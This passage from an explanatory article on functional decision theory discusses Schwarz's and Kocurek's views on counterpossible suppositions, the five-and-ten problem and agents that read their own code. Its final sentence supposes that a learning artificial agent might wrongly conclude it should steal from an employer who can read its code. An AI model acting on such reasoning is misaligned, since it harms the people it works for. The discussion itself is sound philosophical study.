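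He also asks what else the agent should hold fixed when it supposes that FDT's output in one decision problem is different. If FDT's outputs in other problems could change too, FDT might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in another problem. For example, suppose an agent considers taking $10 instead of $5, and its other decisions that day will earn $100. The agent gains $5 if only this output changes, but loses $95 if its other decisions also change and earn nothing.

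*Contaminated Worlds Theory*, a blog post that replies to Schwarz, shows that a single false sum could mean many things. If 6288 + 1048 were not 7336, addition might have an exception for those two numbers, or "1048" might refer to a different number. If the meanings stayed the same, one could subtract from both sides and conclude that 0 is not equal to 0. The post then speculatively suggests a test based on the fact that everything follows from a contradiction. The agent would discard every supposed output from which it could prove anything at all, leaving the output that FDT really recommends. But this test can only identify what a procedure does, so for a program that takes the $5, it would discard the $10.

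### Kocurek's reply

Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, favours CDT but defends FDT on this point. He first argues that most agents do not need to suppose anything impossible. The number of planets might have been nine, although eight could not have been nine. In the same way, a particular mathematical function could not have had a different output, but "my decision procedure" can mean whichever procedure I have, and I might have had another one. Schwarz had asked why Yudkowsky and Soares do not use an ordinary supposition like this. Kocurek argues that such a supposition is enough to get FDT's verdicts in Newcomb's problem and the smoking case.

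Yudkowsky and Soares reject a similar proposal. In their version, the agent imagines using a different function, but the predictor still forecasts the output of the original one. To keep the forecast accurate, the agent has to imagine that the original function behaved differently, which is again impossible. Kocurek's reading can avoid this if the predictor studied the agent. If the agent had always used a different procedure, the predictor would have studied that one and forecast its output correctly.

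The reading works less well if two agents are alike by coincidence. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two species that independently develop the same decision theory. If a member of one species had used a different procedure, there is no obvious reason its counterpart in the other would have too. An FDT agent that wants to treat both choices as one decision still seems to need the impossible supposition.

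The supposition is made impossible by an assumption Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness. An agent that satisfies it is certain that it would have the same procedure even if its procedure had given a different output. Few people satisfy the assumption, since they do not know exactly how they make decisions. Kocurek allows that someone might after years of therapy or a series of brain scans, and that the assumption may be more reasonable for artificial agents that can read their source code.

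A program that knows its own code can still suppose that its programmers had written something else, just as a driver who is certain that her car is red can suppose that she had bought a blue one. In the five-and-ten problem, that supposition gives the right answer, because a program whose code made it output 10 would get $10. Supposing a different output is impossible only if the agent holds its actual code fixed.

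The second part of Kocurek's reply is for agents that do insist on this. Philosophers have developed several accounts of counterpossibles. Some add impossible worlds and select those most like the actual one. In such a world, a function can have the wrong output without everything else being true, which answers Schwarz's first worry. Others extend causal diagrams to include mathematical facts, much as Yudkowsky and Soares do. Kocurek has helped develop a third kind, in which an agent that supposes something impossible temporarily reinterprets the words.

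This third account also answers the worry about probability. A logician who rejects the usual rules for "not" may be less than certain of "A or not A". Her credences can still satisfy the probability axioms if we state the axioms using our "not" instead of hers. Likewise, an agent can suppose what it would call a contradiction while its credences stay coherent by our standards. Schwarz's charge of incoherence therefore isn't decisive. But this reply doesn't show that Joyce's theorem applies to FDT, and Schwarz has another reason to doubt that it does. If FDT recommended refusing to pay a blackmailer, the agent would probably never be blackmailed, and so would never perform the act of refusing.

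None of these accounts yet provides a general method for setting the credences. On the third account, the agent looks for interpretations that make the supposition true and checks what else is true under them. But there are a vast number of interpretations, and Kocurek accepts that the reasonable ones vary with context. An agent that supposes its procedure outputs 10 could imagine changing only that output or the whole procedure. As the example with the $100 shows, its decision may depend on which it imagines changing.

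Kocurek suggests developing separate models for particular applications, or having artificial agents learn which models earn them the most in typical situations. This learning could rule out the belief that a $10 bill is worth nothing, but the agent would have to explore to gain experience of options it is certain to reject. It could also still draw the wrong conclusion about stealing from an employer who can read its code.
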